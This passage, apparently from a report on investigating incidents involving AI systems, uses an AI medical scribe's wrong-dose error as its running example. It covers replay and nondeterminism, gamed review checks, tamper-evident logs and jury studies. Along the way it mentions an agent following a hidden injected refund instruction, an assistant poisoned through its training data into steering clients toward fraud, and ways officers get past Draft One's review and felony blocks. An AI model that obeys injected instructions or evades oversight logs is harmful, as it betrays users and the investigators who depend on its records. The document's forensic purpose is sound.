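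*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the chips running the model disappear first, sometimes before the request has finished. The full text presented to the model usually disappears with the request unless someone logged it. Logs and document stores last longer, though people keep changing the documents. The model itself and its training data are the most stable, but normally only the developer holds them. The clinic can therefore reach evidence that disappears quickly, but it may have no direct contract with the company that holds the most stable evidence.

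They advise collecting the accessible evidence that will disappear soonest. In the wrong-dose case, that probably includes the medication list. A conscientious nurse who notices that the list shows 50 will correct it at once, as she should. Unless the record system keeps old versions, her correction will also erase the best evidence that the list caused the error.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the effect of access with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces this with high confidence to corrupted training examples. The firm can show only that a suspicious document in its store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator, working from outputs, can show that the assistant behaves harmfully but not why. The example shows how competent investigators could reach conclusions of very different strength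 about the same event. It doesn't test Dehghantanha and Homayoun's method, because they chose the ending, and they say that nobody has evaluated the method across real investigations.

### Reading a log and running the system again

A log shows what happened once. Replay means running the same AI system again on the same inputs to see whether it behaves the same way. If a number is 15 in both the transcript and the list but 50 in the draft, the log establishes that the model made an error, and replay could show whether it makes that error regularly.

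Just reading the logs can reveal a lot. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from a test in which AI agents handle airline customers. They found that mistakes and ambiguities in the test had lowered the agents' scores on one measure of reliability by nearly 50%, which anyone looking only at the scores would have blamed on the agents.

The step that caused a failure is hard to find in a long log. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund looks like the cause, but that step only carried out the decision made just before it. Shah reports that when language models read logs to find the step responsible for a failure, the best accuracy on one benchmark was about 14%. That benchmark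 dates from 2025, so current models may do much better.

Shah's alternative is to rerun the agent many times from a chosen step, letting it make that decision again. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, the step is judged to have mattered. But rerunning from an early step also repeats all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can seem important only because the agent got another chance at the decision that mattered. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still makes a measurable difference.

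Some failures happen only when two things go wrong together. In one artificial test, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both failed, and Shah's method gave them nearly equal shares of the blame (0.44 and 0.45) and a third step almost none. That is encouraging, but Shah checked the method only on artificial systems with known causes. The wrong dose similarly required both a draft that listed the dose as 50 and a doctor who let it through. Investigators could rerun the scribe as often as they liked, but they couldn't test how the doctor would handle the same draft on an ordinary morning, because the doctor now knew that something had gone wrong.

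Engineers also use "replay" to mean something closer to playing back a recording. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that repeats a run using the saved responses of the model and tools instead of requesting new ones, so the result is the same every time. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a similar recording for groups of AI agents. The recording includes each exchange with a model or tool, the order of events and how the events depended on one another.

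Playback could reveal a fault in the scribe's ordinary software. If the model's saved response contained 15 but the scaffolding put 50 in the note, playing the run back should produce 50 again, and an engineer could find the faulty line of code. But playback can't show how often the model itself would write 50, because it reuses the saved response instead of running the model again.

### Why the same prompt can give different drafts

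A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, it gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature setting is *T*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

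where the sum covers all the possible tokens. The software then usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities.

After writing "prednisone", the scribe might have only two possible next tokens, "15" with a score of 4 and "50" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "50" is 1/(1 + e³), or about 4.7%. At a temperature of 0.5, it is about 0.25%, or one draft in 400. Lower temperatures make the highest-scoring token more likely, and a temperature of zero normally means that the software always picks it.

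This kind of randomness is reproducible in principle. Computers generate "random" choices from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed, model, inputs and computing conditions will give the same draft.

Drafts can differ even at temperature zero, where there is no random choice left to make. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add things up can change the result slightly. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

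The main cause of this variation is how busy the service is, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The clinic's draft could therefore depend on how many other people were using the same model at that moment. Many engineers had blamed graphics chips, which do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that this explanation is incomplete, because a chip that repeats the same large multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same answer each time.

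The resulting score differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. But once one token changes, the model generates everything after it from different text. The forum summary reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, and that all 1,000 answers matched after Thinking Machines changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of chips also alter the outputs, especially in models that reason at length before answering, because an early difference can affect more of the text that follows.

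A single rerun therefore proves very little. If the model writes 50 in one draft out of 100 from these inputs, 20 reruns would miss the problem about 82% of the time. It would take roughly 300 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An investigator who ran the scribe twice and got 15 both times would be wrong to clear the model.

Repeated runs are also the best way to test a suspected cause. The investigator could run the scribe 200 times with the old medication list, which contained the wrong dose of 50, and 200 times with a corrected list. If 50 appeared in 120 of the first set and none of the second, that would be strong evidence that the old list caused the error. If it appeared equally often in both, the wrong dose in the old list would be a coincidence.

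### What replay needs

The investigator has to keep every input that could have affected the draft the same as it was originally, or they are testing a different system. The table adapts Hydari and Iqbal's account of where variation comes from.

| Needed for replay | In the wrong-dose case | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The version that wrote this draft | The model's developer |
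| Hidden instructions | The system prompt and the clinic's note template | The scribe's supplier; the clinic |
| Retrieved documents | The medication list as the scribe fetched it | The clinic, if its record system keeps old versions |
| Tool state | What the record system returned, including any errors | The supplier or the clinic, if either logged it |
| Settings | Temperature, seed and other limits on the choice of tokens | The supplier |
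| Computing conditions | The chips used and the size of the batch | The model's developer, if anyone |

The investigator can do without some of these. Nobody is likely to know the size of a batch from three weeks ago, but rerunning the model many times under ordinary conditions would show the range of drafts it tends to produce. According to Shah, some developers no longer let customers set a temperature, so Shah measures how often a replay matches the original instead of assuming that it will. Shah also found that a model running on a local computer, with a fixed seed and no other users, replayed exactly. A hospital that ran its own scribe could get exact replays in the same way.

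A wrong model version or medication list would be much more damaging, because the reruns could then lead to a confident conclusion about the wrong system. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers sometimes change the model without changing its name. OpenAI has offered customers a "system fingerprint" to help them track such changes, but it is useful only if the scribe's supplier saved it with the draft. Dehghantanha and Homayoun go further, proposing a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties each output to the model version, settings and documents used to produce it. They note that the EU AI Act doesn't define such a record, although its logging rules are a step toward one.

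*Chronicle* (2026), which describes a tool for testing AI agents, warns that recordings good enough for replay copy prompts and may contain personal data, so the tool removes sensitive values before saving anything. This suits software testing better than clinical use. Replacing a patient's name with a placeholder probably wouldn't affect the recommended dose, but removing her other medicines might, and the model would then be replayed on a different input.

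### When the model has been withdrawn

Developers retire models, so the model that produced the draft may no longer be available if an investigation starts a year later. The clinic could still use the log to identify misheard audio or a clinician's edit. But it couldn't replay the draft to find out how often the model made the error or whether the medication list caused it.

Testing the replacement model is a poor substitute. If the new model writes 15 every time, the developer may have fixed the fault, or the fault may have been elsewhere. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would treat findings from a replacement model as low-confidence evidence about behaviour, which seems right.

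A developer can stop selling access to a model and still keep a copy of its files. Ezell and colleagues want developers to set up secure programmes through which investigators of serious incidents could use the same version of the model in the same computing environment. A hospital using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, could keep its own copy.

Ordinary logs can fill part of the gap. If the retired scribe drafted 20,000 notes for the clinic, an investigator could search them for doses that differ from the transcripts. The inputs wouldn't be identical, so this couldn't isolate a cause as precisely as replay, but a dozen other notes with "fifteen" in the transcript and 50 in the draft would strongly suggest that the model was prone to this error. This only works if the clinic kept logs of notes that seemed fine at the time.

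### Reconstructing the Flash Crash

The wrong dose might involve a clinic, a scribe supplier, a model developer and a pharmacy. Financial regulators faced a far larger version of this problem after May 6, 2010, when broad US market indices fell about 5% in five minutes and recovered minutes later. More than 300 stocks and exchange-traded funds fell over 60%, and some shares worth $30 or more sold for a penny.

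Many traders suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn, leaving nobody to fill orders to sell. To check, investigators needed each exchange's order book, the list of offers to buy and sell still waiting to be filled, as well as records of completed trades.

Reconstructing the futures trading was fairly straightforward. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had the full order book for the main contract tied to the S&P 500 index, and by early July its staff could show second by second how the buyers had disappeared. But shares traded on many exchanges, some of which couldn't supply their order books. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the release adopting the rule for a single market-wide database, reports that the agency's staff tried to rebuild the missing books from existing audit trails. They could link the sources well enough to follow trading in one stock, but couldn't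 reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in order.

Investigators eventually combined order-book data from four exchanges, more than 5.3 billion records in all. They needed nearly five months to produce an accurate picture, which covered only an estimated 90% of the day's trades and orders.

These records were enough to show that buyers had withdrawn from the futures contract before they withdrew from the shares. The investigators could establish this only once they had both sets of records in sequence, but they didn't need the missing 10% or have to rerun the market. An investigator of the wrong dose could likewise reach a sound conclusion from an incomplete log, as long as it covered the steps where the possible explanations differ.

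Some reforms went ahead before the slow reconstruction was finished. Regulators published a preliminary report after twelve days and quickly introduced trial circuit breakers, which pause trading in a stock after a sharp price move, though no one could yet say definitively what had caused the crash. The full joint report, which the SEC (2010) announced on October 1, gave them a firmer basis for lasting changes. An advisory committee's recommendations followed in February 2011, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The SEC had already proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, but the five months of work behind the report became one of the agency's main arguments for adopting it. A clinic could likewise require a second check of every steroid dose this week and look for the cause afterwards.

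Both of the SEC's technical problems could occur in the wrong-dose case. The 50-milligram figure might appear in the draft, the signed note, the prescription, the pharmacy's record and an updated medication list. An investigator might count these as five independent confirmations when four are copies of one error.

The order of events could be just as misleading if the two systems' clocks disagreed. Suppose the record system shows that a nurse corrected the medication list from 50 to 15 at 10:02, and the supplier's log shows the scribe fetching the list at 10:04. The model looks responsible, because the scribe should have received the corrected list. But if the supplier's clock was three minutes fast, the scribe fetched the list at 10:01, when it still showed 50.

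## How logs are gamed, ignored and altered

The wrong-dose investigation depended on people having done what the logs recorded, and on nobody having changed the logs since. Investigators can't count on either. People also do some work that isn't logged, and they sometimes ignore warning signs in the logs.

### Signing for a review

An officer using Draft One must type their name under an acknowledgement before submitting a report or copying the whole narrative. In the default wording, the officer states that they have "reviewed the report in detail". Departments can write their own version, but the log keeps the full text of whatever the officer signed, so a defence lawyer can find out exactly what the officer claimed. However, an officer can type their name in a few seconds without having read the report.

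Departments can switch on two stricter checks of the kind that Senator Pitcher wanted Utah's police to tell the public about. One inserts absurd sentences into the draft, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. In one example from Axon's guide, a spy network turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". An officer who skims the draft will notice the squirrels, but may still miss a plausible error, such as "stepped forward" where the suspect backed away. A harder test would change a realistic detail, such as the colour of a car, and record whether the officer corrected it. Departments could use this test in training, but in a real report a missed change could end up in evidence.

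The other check requires the officer to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. An officer who changes too few either can't submit the report or sees a warning, depending on the department's settings. Deleting or moving words counts as changing them.

Suppose a department requires officers to change at least 10% of the words in a Draft One report, and the draft is 400 words long. An officer who moves a 40-word paragraph from the top to the bottom without reading it would apparently pass. An officer who watches the whole video and corrects "stepped forward" to "backed away" has changed only two words, and would have to change another 38 needlessly to file the corrected report. If the department saves the original draft, an investigator would then have to find the one real correction among those changes.

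Officers can also copy part of a draft without signing for it. Draft One lets them copy the narrative 250 characters at a time, up to half its length, before they have to sign. The log would then show a request for a draft but no signature, just as it would if the officer had abandoned the draft. Departments can have the software add a line disclosing AI use, but officers can delete it. A keyword search like the one in Palm Beach County would miss any report from which the line had been deleted, although Axon's log would still record the request.

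The software can fail too. Axon told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers bypass the review safeguards at least three times, according to EFF.

Axon's log is more useful for catching officers who mislabel an incident. By default, Draft One won't write reports that involve a felony charge or an arrest, though departments can allow both. The officer supplies this information, so an officer whose request is blocked could try again and call the felony a misdemeanour. Each time an officer requests a draft, the log records the incident type, the charge level and whether there was an arrest, so a supervisor can see a blocked request followed by a relabelled one.

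A logged change of label is much stronger evidence than a signature, because the officer creates it by trying to get around the rule. It doesn't prove bad faith, since the first label may have been a mistake. The log doesn't stop the officer either, so somebody has to read it and compare the second label with the charge in the final report. The log also records changes to the settings, so an investigator can find out which checks the department was using when the officer signed.

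### The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts

Hospitals have much more experience with checks that people click through. When a doctor orders a drug that may be unsafe for the patient, the prescribing software shows an alert. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, and the software usually prompts for a reason and saves it.

Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers received in 2023 at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, and found that prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

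The most common recorded reason, given for 42.8% of the overrides, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". In informal conversations, doctors at the hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often see these alerts coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. An investigator who reads the recorded reason as evidence that the doctor had considered the danger might therefore be wrong. The conversations don't show how many of the recorded reasons are meaningless.

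The override rates support what the doctors said. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the other alerts. If doctors respond to serious and minor warnings in almost the same way, an override in the log is very weak evidence of whether the doctor thought about that warning.

Many of the reasons that staff at two Saudi hospitals recorded for overriding medication alerts were useless. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts between June 2015 and December 2017, of which staff overrode 95.2%. The entry was "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 37.7% of the overrides and "Physician Approved Override", which adds only that a physician approved it, for another 43.3%. Staff typed their own explanation in 13,461 cases,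 and 68% of those were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

A sensible reason can also be misleading. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined alerts about dangerous drug combinations in primary care, where the most common reason for an override was "will monitor as recommended". Among 121 overrides with this reason that reviewers judged appropriate, the monitoring had taken place in only 35.5%. Some of the doctors may have meant to do it and forgotten. An investigator should look for the blood test or follow-up visit that the doctor promised, since other parts of the patient's record will show whether it happened.

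Many of these overrides were probably reasonable. In Birmingham, 70% of the alerts concerned a drug that the patient had received before, and in over half of all cases the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Pharmacists who reviewed 307 of the Saudi overrides judged 79% appropriate, but they approved only 16 of 37 overrides of alerts about newly recorded allergies. Doctors who see so many unnecessary warnings presumably stop reading them and then miss some of the important ones.

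Hospitals could use the same logs to find bad alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) found that eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides from January to June 2023. One of them appeared whenever a doctor began reviewing a new patient's medicines before the pharmacist had finished. But staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said their hospital's information systems department counts an alert as successful if it works as designed, whether or not anyone acts on it.

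A clinic that makes doctors confirm they have read each AI draft should expect similar results. If the doctor in the wrong-dose case had clicked "reviewed" on every note for a year, her click on this one would be very weak evidence that she had read it. A record that she had played back the part of the consultation about the dose would be much stronger evidence.

### Messages on personal phones

Bankers who discussed business by text message on their own phones left nothing in their employers' records, whereas officers and doctors who click through a check at least leave a trace of having done so. SEC rules require brokers to keep communications about their business, but a firm can't keep messages it never receives. Regulators call such messages "off-channel" communications.

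The SEC began penalising firms for off-channel communications in December 2021. By late 2024 it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties, or very roughly $20 million per firm, according to its own totals, quoted in BCLP's *SEC off-channel communications enforcement sweep continues*. These totals exclude penalties from the CFTC's own cases. More than 70 of the firms and over $600 million of the penalties came in the 2024 fiscal year. In January 2025 another 12 firms agreed to pay a total of over $63 million. Their penalties ranged from $600,000, for a broker that had reported itself, to $12 million, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland AIM* (2025).

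The failures were widespread and involved senior staff. In cases announced in September 2024, the SEC found "pervasive and longstanding use" of unapproved communication methods at every firm but one, according to Finextra's *SEC hits more firms with penalties over recordkeeping failures*. The exception, Qatalyst, paid no penalty because it had reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem. Even there, the missing messages included some from senior leaders, and the failures had continued after the SEC announced its first cases in 2021. The SEC also charged firms with failing to supervise their employees. Managers who text about business themselves can't easily stop their staff from doing it.

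The firms in the January 2025 settlements admitted the facts, so the practice was almost certainly common. The penalties may not have ended it. The law firm White & Case suggested in *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* that the change of administration might end the enforcement campaign. In 2026 the SEC put possible changes to brokers' recordkeeping requirements on its agenda, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*.

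These cases concerned messages between people, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. But a banker whose firm stores every prompt has a similar reason to switch to a personal account. The San Diego police order banning unapproved AI programs shows that at least one employer has considered this risk, but not how many staff use such programs.

Unapproved AI use would probably be harder to detect than unapproved texting. A text message has a recipient, so investigators who can't get it from one phone may find it on another. A chatbot conversation may exist only in the user's account and on the AI company's servers, and the firm may have no right to see either.

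A firm could look for signs of unapproved AI use when it introduces logging. If staff suddenly use the approved chatbot less, but a detector finds as much AI-written text in their documents as before, many of them have probably moved to other tools. The firm might then get better records by logging less, or by promising not to use staff's prompts to judge their performance.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

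Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute software failure on August 1, 2012. Its systems had been sending emails about the fault since 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A feature called Power Peg did part of this work until 2003, when Knight stopped using it but left its code on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the function that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

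In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, reusing the flag, or software switch, that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, they switched Power Peg back on. It kept sending orders to the market because its check for when to stop no longer worked. Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

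Before 9:30, Knight's systems sent 97 emails to a group of staff, about one every 55 seconds, but nobody acted on them. Customers' orders for pre-market trading had triggered the emails, which referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled".

Staff didn't use the emails once trading began, either. While trying to find the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse. Every email named the feature at fault, so someone who had read them might have avoided this mistake.

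The SEC concluded that including the emails in Knight's routine monitoring could have prevented the disaster, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC's order doesn't give the number they received on a normal day. The wording was also unhelpful, because "Power Peg disabled" would reassure anyone who knew that Power Peg should be off.

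When the market opened, senior staff did notice another warning, a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the screen didn't display the limit, and because the account held trades from several sources, they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. No automatic control stopped the orders.

Knight also had a certification that nobody had read carefully. Brokers' chief executives must certify each year that their risk controls comply with the SEC's rule. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive instead certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, rather than that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he hadn't noticed it. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

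Turning every such email into an alarm would have been a poor solution, because Knight's staff might have come to treat the alarms as Birmingham's doctors treat allergy alerts. The SEC suggested a more selective control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Millions of orders going out for 212 coming in would have been unmistakable. An AI scribe could have a similar control that interrupts the doctor only when a dose in the draft differs from the dose in the transcript. In the wrong-dose case, this would have caught a model error or an outdated medication list before the doctor signed. It would have missed misheard audio, because the transcript would also have contained "fifty".

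### Hospital logs that staff could delete

An unread log can still help an investigator afterwards, unless someone has changed or deleted it. In late 2012 and early 2013, the inspector general of the US health department surveyed 864 hospitals about the audit logs in their health-record systems, and 95% replied (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology*, 2013).

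| What hospitals reported | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| The audit log runs at all times | 96% |
| The hospital can delete the log | 44% |
| The hospital can disable the log | 33% |
| The hospital can edit the log | 11% |
| The log records when someone disables it | 61% |
| The log records how text got into the chart, such as by typing or pasting | 44% |

The hospitals said that only certain people, such as system administrators, could delete, disable or edit the logs. This helps stop a doctor from hiding a mistake, but a hospital could still have one of those people alter the logs. One software supplier said that any programmer could delete the log.

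A third of hospitals in the survey said they could disable the logs in their software, but all four suppliers that the inspector general interviewed said customers couldn't. Some hospitals may have misunderstood their own software, or the suppliers may have meant only that ordinary users couldn't disable the logs. The survey doesn't show that anyone had tampered with a log.

The last row of the table matters most for AI use. If a doctor asks a chatbot for a summary on another screen and pastes it into the chart, the hospital's log may be the only evidence that she didn't type it there. In 2013, more than half of hospitals wouldn't have had that evidence. A log that recorded the pasting still wouldn't show where the text came from, because doctors also paste from their own earlier notes.

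The inspector general's staff visited eight hospitals. All eight used their logs to protect privacy, for example by catching employees who had looked up a celebrity's chart, but none used them to detect fraud. Romney and Hayward (2014), two lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, a firm that advises health-care providers, thought this unsurprising. In *Emerging EHR Risks*, they described audit logs as "often cumbersome and very difficult to decipher".

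The inspector general recommended that logs run whenever anyone can view or change a record. The federal office that certifies health-record software agreed to propose such a rule, but the certification criteria it published in 2015 still allowed products to let a limited group of users disable the log. The product had to record that they had done so, prevent changes to the entries through the software itself, and be able to detect whether someone had altered the log another way. An administrator, or an AI agent with an administrator's permissions, could still create a gap, though an investigator would at least know when it began and ended.

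### The Post Office and Horizon

People can also do great harm by trusting a record that is wrong. Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, recorded the transactions in each British branch. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors won more than 900 convictions in cases that involved Horizon's data.

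In December 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute.

The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters in cases related to benefits fraud, with support from the Post Office, and its review of those cases was still going slowly in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), last updated in October, tracks the government's progress on the public inquiry's recommendations.

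A legal presumption made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A subpostmaster had to raise a real doubt about Horizon, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the best evidence of its bugs. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it.

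There is a reasonable case for some presumption of this kind, because without one a prosecutor might have to call an expert to prove that a breathalyser or a phone company's billing system worked, even when nobody had reason to doubt it. But the presumption does not suit large, frequently updated software well, because such software can work correctly a million times and fail on the next transaction.

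The same difficulty could arise with a log of AI use. Suppose the clinic's log shows that the doctor had the draft open for four seconds, but she insists she read it for two minutes. She would need to show the log might be wrong, but the scribe's supplier would hold the records of earlier timing faults. A fairer rule would require anyone relying on a disputed log to disclose the software's known faults, its recent updates and who could change the entries.

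### What a hash chain can prove

A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes to its entries. It usually relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The code is always the same for a given text, and changing a single character of the text changes the code completely. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same code.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

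*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), entry *i*)

Here *H* is the hash function, *h*(*i*) is the code for entry *i*, and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. The table shows a three-entry log from the wrong-dose case. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original code | Code if someone changes entry 1 to "15 mg" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 10:00, scribe drafts "50 mg" | 7C2E | B913 |
| 2. 10:04, doctor opens draft | 41A8 | 0D6F |
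| 3. 10:04, doctor signs note | E05B | 92C4 |

Suppose the scribe's supplier wants to hide the model's error and changes entry 1 to "15 mg". The signed note still lists 50, so the doctor now appears to have introduced the mistake. But the code for entry 1 should now be B913. Each later code depends on the one before it, so the codes for entries 2 and 3 should change too. If the supplier leaves the old codes in place, anyone who repeats the calculation will find that they don't match.

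A more careful supplier would replace all three codes, and the altered log would look consistent. Only someone who had kept the original final code, E05B, could detect the change. The clinic therefore needs to send the latest code to an outside organisation regularly, perhaps every hour. This wouldn't disclose patient information, since the code alone doesn't reveal the entries. The outside copy would also show if the supplier had deleted entry 3. The log alone would not, because the two remaining entries would still form a valid chain.

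This protection begins only when the software writes the entry. If a bug had made the scribe log "15 mg" while putting "50 mg" in the note, the chain would have preserved the false entry and every code would have matched. A chain in Horizon would also have preserved its false shortfalls. It could have exposed Fujitsu staff who altered old transactions, but not necessarily those who inserted new ones, because the software might have added those to the chain like any others.

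A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the doctor had checked the dose with a chatbot on her phone between 10:00 and 10:04, the three entries and their codes would be the same. Removing entry 2 later would break the chain, but if the software had never recorded that event, entry 3 would follow entry 1 and the chain would be valid.

To find missing entries, an investigator needs a second record that someone else keeps. If the model's developer billed for 1,000 drafts last month and the scribe's log contains 990, ten are missing from the log, even if its chain is intact. That comparison wouldn't reveal the doctor's chatbot conversation, because the clinic never paid for it.

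## Does a record make its author look more at fault?

Professionals who expect a record to count against them have a reason to avoid making one. Researchers have tested this fear in studies of mock jurors and radiologists and found it partly justified. How much a record counts against a professional depends on what else it contains.

### A flagged scan

The main experiment appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues recruited 1,334 adults living in the US whose primary language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Each read a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans. In the account given to 652 of them, the radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and the patient suffered irreversible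 brain damage. The other 682 read about a radiologist who had missed a lung cancer and a patient who died.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the story and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who said no, siding with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

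| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, with its error rate | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, with its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A recorded AI warning raised the share of people siding with the patient by almost 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 13.5 in the cancer case, compared with the version that didn't mention AI. A record that the AI had also missed the abnormality gave the radiologist no clear benefit, since the six-point drop in support for the patient in the bleed case could easily be chance.

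Based on these figures, a radiologist would prefer that nobody kept the AI's output. But people in the first group had no reason to think any output was missing. The experiment didn't test how jurors would react if they learned that a hospital had used AI and then deleted the result. They might assume the result was damaging.

In the bleed case, the penalty disappeared when people were told that the AI had a false discovery rate of 50%, meaning that half the scans it flagged were normal. A good AI can have a rate that high if the condition is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 45 of those along with 5% of the other 950. Just over half of the roughly 93 flagged scans would be normal. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein said that without error rates, people may fall into thinking "AI is magic".

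When the AI had also missed the bleed, the error rate was its false omission rate of 1%, meaning that only one in 100 of the scans it passed as normal contained a bleed. People may have concluded that a bleed missed by such an AI must have been hard to see. In the cancer case, the error rates shifted opinion by only six or seven points, which could be due to chance with roughly 136 people in each group.

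Both error rates happened to favour the defence. If only 5% of the AI's warnings were false, telling the jury so would presumably help the patient. A hospital that logged every warning and whether it turned out to be correct could calculate the rate for the version it was using, but it wouldn't know in advance which side that number would help.

Another experiment suggests that the effect extends beyond radiology. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had consulted an AI system before a treatment that went wrong. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the test with 1,202 US adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily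 on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a doctor who either followed or rejected the AI's advice when choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, and they rated the reasonableness of the decision from 1 to 7.

The most useful comparison is between doctors who gave the same non-standard dose. US adults rated the doctor 5.16 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.74 if it had recommended the standard one. The difference was about three-quarters of a point when German doctors did the rating, and almost zero when the German public did. These effects are modest, and even the doctor who overrode the AI's standard advice scored above the midpoint of the scale.

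### Recording what came first

Bernstein's team returned to the brain bleed in a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. A 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and the doctors need to rule out bleeding before giving a blood thinner. The AI flags the scan, the radiologist sees no bleed, and the drug makes the bleeding worse. All 282 participants read that the radiologist had rejected a correct warning. They differed only in what they read about how the radiologist had worked:

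- In the single-read version, the radiologist examined the scan once, already knowing the AI's result. Of 142 people, 106 (75%) sided with the patient.
- In the double-read version, the radiologist examined it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, and reached the same conclusion both times. Of 140 people, 74 (53%) sided with the patient.

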